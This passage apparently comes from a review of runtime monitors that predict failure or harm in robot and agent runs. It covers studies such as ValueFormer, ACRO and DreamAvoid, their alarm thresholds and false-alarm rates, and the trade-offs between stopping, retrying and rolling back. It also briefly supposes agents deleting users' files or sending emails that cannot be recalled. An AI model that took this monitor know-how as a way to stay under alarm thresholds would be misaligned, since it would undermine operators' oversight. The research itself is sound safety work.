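Researchers can test timing more directly on robots, because they can read value estimates while the robot works and check whether it could still recover. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* defines a failed run's point of no return as the earliest tested moment from which the estimated chance of success stays at or below 0.1. With four continuations from each moment, an estimate that low means that none of them succeeded.

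The study used 500 simulated runs on ten household tasks. A simple classifier used features of the robot model's hidden states, averaged over 40 steps, to predict whether the run would fail. Before the point of no return, its AUROC was 0.71 (95% interval 0.62 to 0.79). The table shows the results at three alarm thresholds in runs of up to 520 steps.

| Alarm threshold | Successful runs flagged | Failures flagged before the point of no return | Median warning |
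|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

The robot often had time to recover after an alarm, but catching 88% of failures in time meant interrupting 64% of successful runs. At the middle threshold, the alarm interrupted a quarter of successful runs but caught 55% of failures in time. The classifier may also have relied heavily on recognising the task. Success rates ranged from 12% to 80% across the ten tasks, and a predictor using only these rates would have an AUROC of about 0.70 over all 500 runs. The comparison is rough because the test before the point of no return used only 25 failures.

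Sudden rises in the predicted chance of failure were poor early warnings, since 83% of them came after the estimated chance of success had fallen to 0.1 or below. The point of no return is uncertain because it is estimated from few continuations, and one that starts late may fail only because time runs out. It also applies to only one policy, so a person might still be able to rescue a run that the robot can't.

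Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (*ValueFormer*, 2026) trained a monitor on a robot that makes sandwiches while an operator supervises and can take control. A small network reads eight seconds of camera images and joint positions and produces two scores, one that changes smoothly and tracks progress through the task and one that responds sharply to mistakes. The progress score isn't quite a value in the sense used so far, because its training target is the same in failed and successful runs until the stage where the mistake happened.

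Sa and colleagues first trained the sharp score on mistakes that people had marked by hand. They then took a set of 134 runs with 333 operator takeovers, kept 24 runs for testing, and added the takeovers from the other 110 to the training data. At a threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary frames, the added data raised the share of mistakes flagged before the takeover from 35% to 95%, and the median warning time from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds. Average precision rose from 0.38 to 0.82.

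The operators generally fixed the problem and handed control back, so these warnings probably came while a person could still recover the task. But the training labels placed the start of each mistake 1.5 seconds before the takeover, so part of the warning's lead time came from the labels. The false alarm rate is also per frame, and a typical 73-second run has about 146 frames, so around seven would be flagged even if nothing went wrong. However, the monitor alerts the operator only if a high score persists.

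Sa and colleagues did not test automatic stopping. They used the scores to weight the robot's training data, and the robot then completed 17 of 20 sandwiches instead of 14. That difference could be chance, and it didn't come from acting on an alarm.

### Returning the robot to a better position

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ACRO*, use a critic to control both the alarm and the intervention. They trained it on about 1,200 uninterrupted runs in each of two simulated environments. It estimates the robot's chance of success from its current state and its chance if it carries out the proposed action. When recent action estimates suggest failure, the software finds the earlier position with the highest estimated chance of success, moves the arm back along a shortened version of its path, and lets the same policy continue. They set the threshold so that about 20% of successful runs would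 raise an alarm.

When the critic triggered returns, success rose from 49.6% to 60.0% in one environment and from 60.7% to 68.0% in a second. On a real robot, it rose from 26 to 39 of 60 attempts. The return movements counted toward the time limit. In the second environment, Lee and colleagues also tested returns on a fixed schedule, which happened about as often as the critic's.

| When the robot returns | Failures recovered | Successes disrupted | r | d | Change in success |
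|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the critic raises an alarm | 70 of 236 | 26 of 364 | 0.30 | 0.07 | +7.3 points |
| On a fixed schedule | 50 of 236 | 57 of 364 | 0.21 | 0.16 | −1.2 points |

Better prediction came with better outcomes here, unlike in the experiments by Vasudev and colleagues. Among four critic designs, the one with the highest AUROC (0.939) also had the highest success rate (77.6%), while the main design scored 0.897 and 71.3%. One possible reason is that the robot policy resumes from a new camera image and receives no warning that could lead it to abandon a sound plan. The main harm from a false alarm may then be the time spent returning the arm.

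The return moves the arm but leaves objects where they are, so it can't undo everything. This may be why the method gained 17 successes and lost 14 on pick-and-place tasks, but gained 33 and lost 4 on tasks such as opening doors and drawers.

*DreamAvoid* (2026) intervenes before the robot acts. A trigger detects the one or two seconds before a delicate contact, such as a plug meeting a socket. The policy then proposes eight short sequences of actions, a second model predicts a video of each result, and a value model picks the most promising sequence. This happens one to three times per run. Success on four real tasks rose from 48.8% to 72.5%, with 160 attempts for each method. Choosing at random among the proposals gave 45.0%, so the gain depended on the evaluation and not just on trying different actions.

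### When the alarm is about harm

Ending the run can be enough to prevent harm. When the alarm predicts failure instead, the intervention has to make the task succeed, or at least save enough computation to justify losing some runs that would have succeeded.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs would end badly, and an alarm comes in time for 16 of them but also interrupts 49 of the other 980. If the bad ending is a failed task, stopping the flagged runs prevents no failures and loses 49 successes. Restarting them might rescue 20% of the flagged failures (about three tasks) but lose 30% of the flagged successes (about 15). If the bad ending is harm, stopping the flagged runs prevents 16 harmful outcomes but loses 49 good results. That is worthwhile if one harmful outcome is more than about three times as bad as one lost result, regardless of the agent's ability to recover.

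The best response to an alarm also depends on what triggered it. Retrying may help if the agent took a harmful action by chance, but it gives a user who is deliberately seeking dangerous instructions another opportunity to get them. After a warning, the model that was about to cause the harm still generates the next action. Rolling back works only if the software can reverse the effects, so it can't retrieve an email the agent has already sent.

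The deadlines also differ, because an alarm about failure has to come while the task can still succeed, and an alarm about harm has to come before the harmful act. A robot that can no longer place a pan correctly may still have time to avoid dropping it, and a coding agent that can no longer pass its tests may still be several steps away from deleting a user's files.

Stopping a run can be dangerous when it acts on the world. *DreamAvoid* notes in its ethics statement that pausing a robot to evaluate its next action can create physical risks. Similarly, an agent stopped halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable. Before ending such a run, the operator needs a way to make the system safe, such as lowering the robot's load or restoring the database from a copy.
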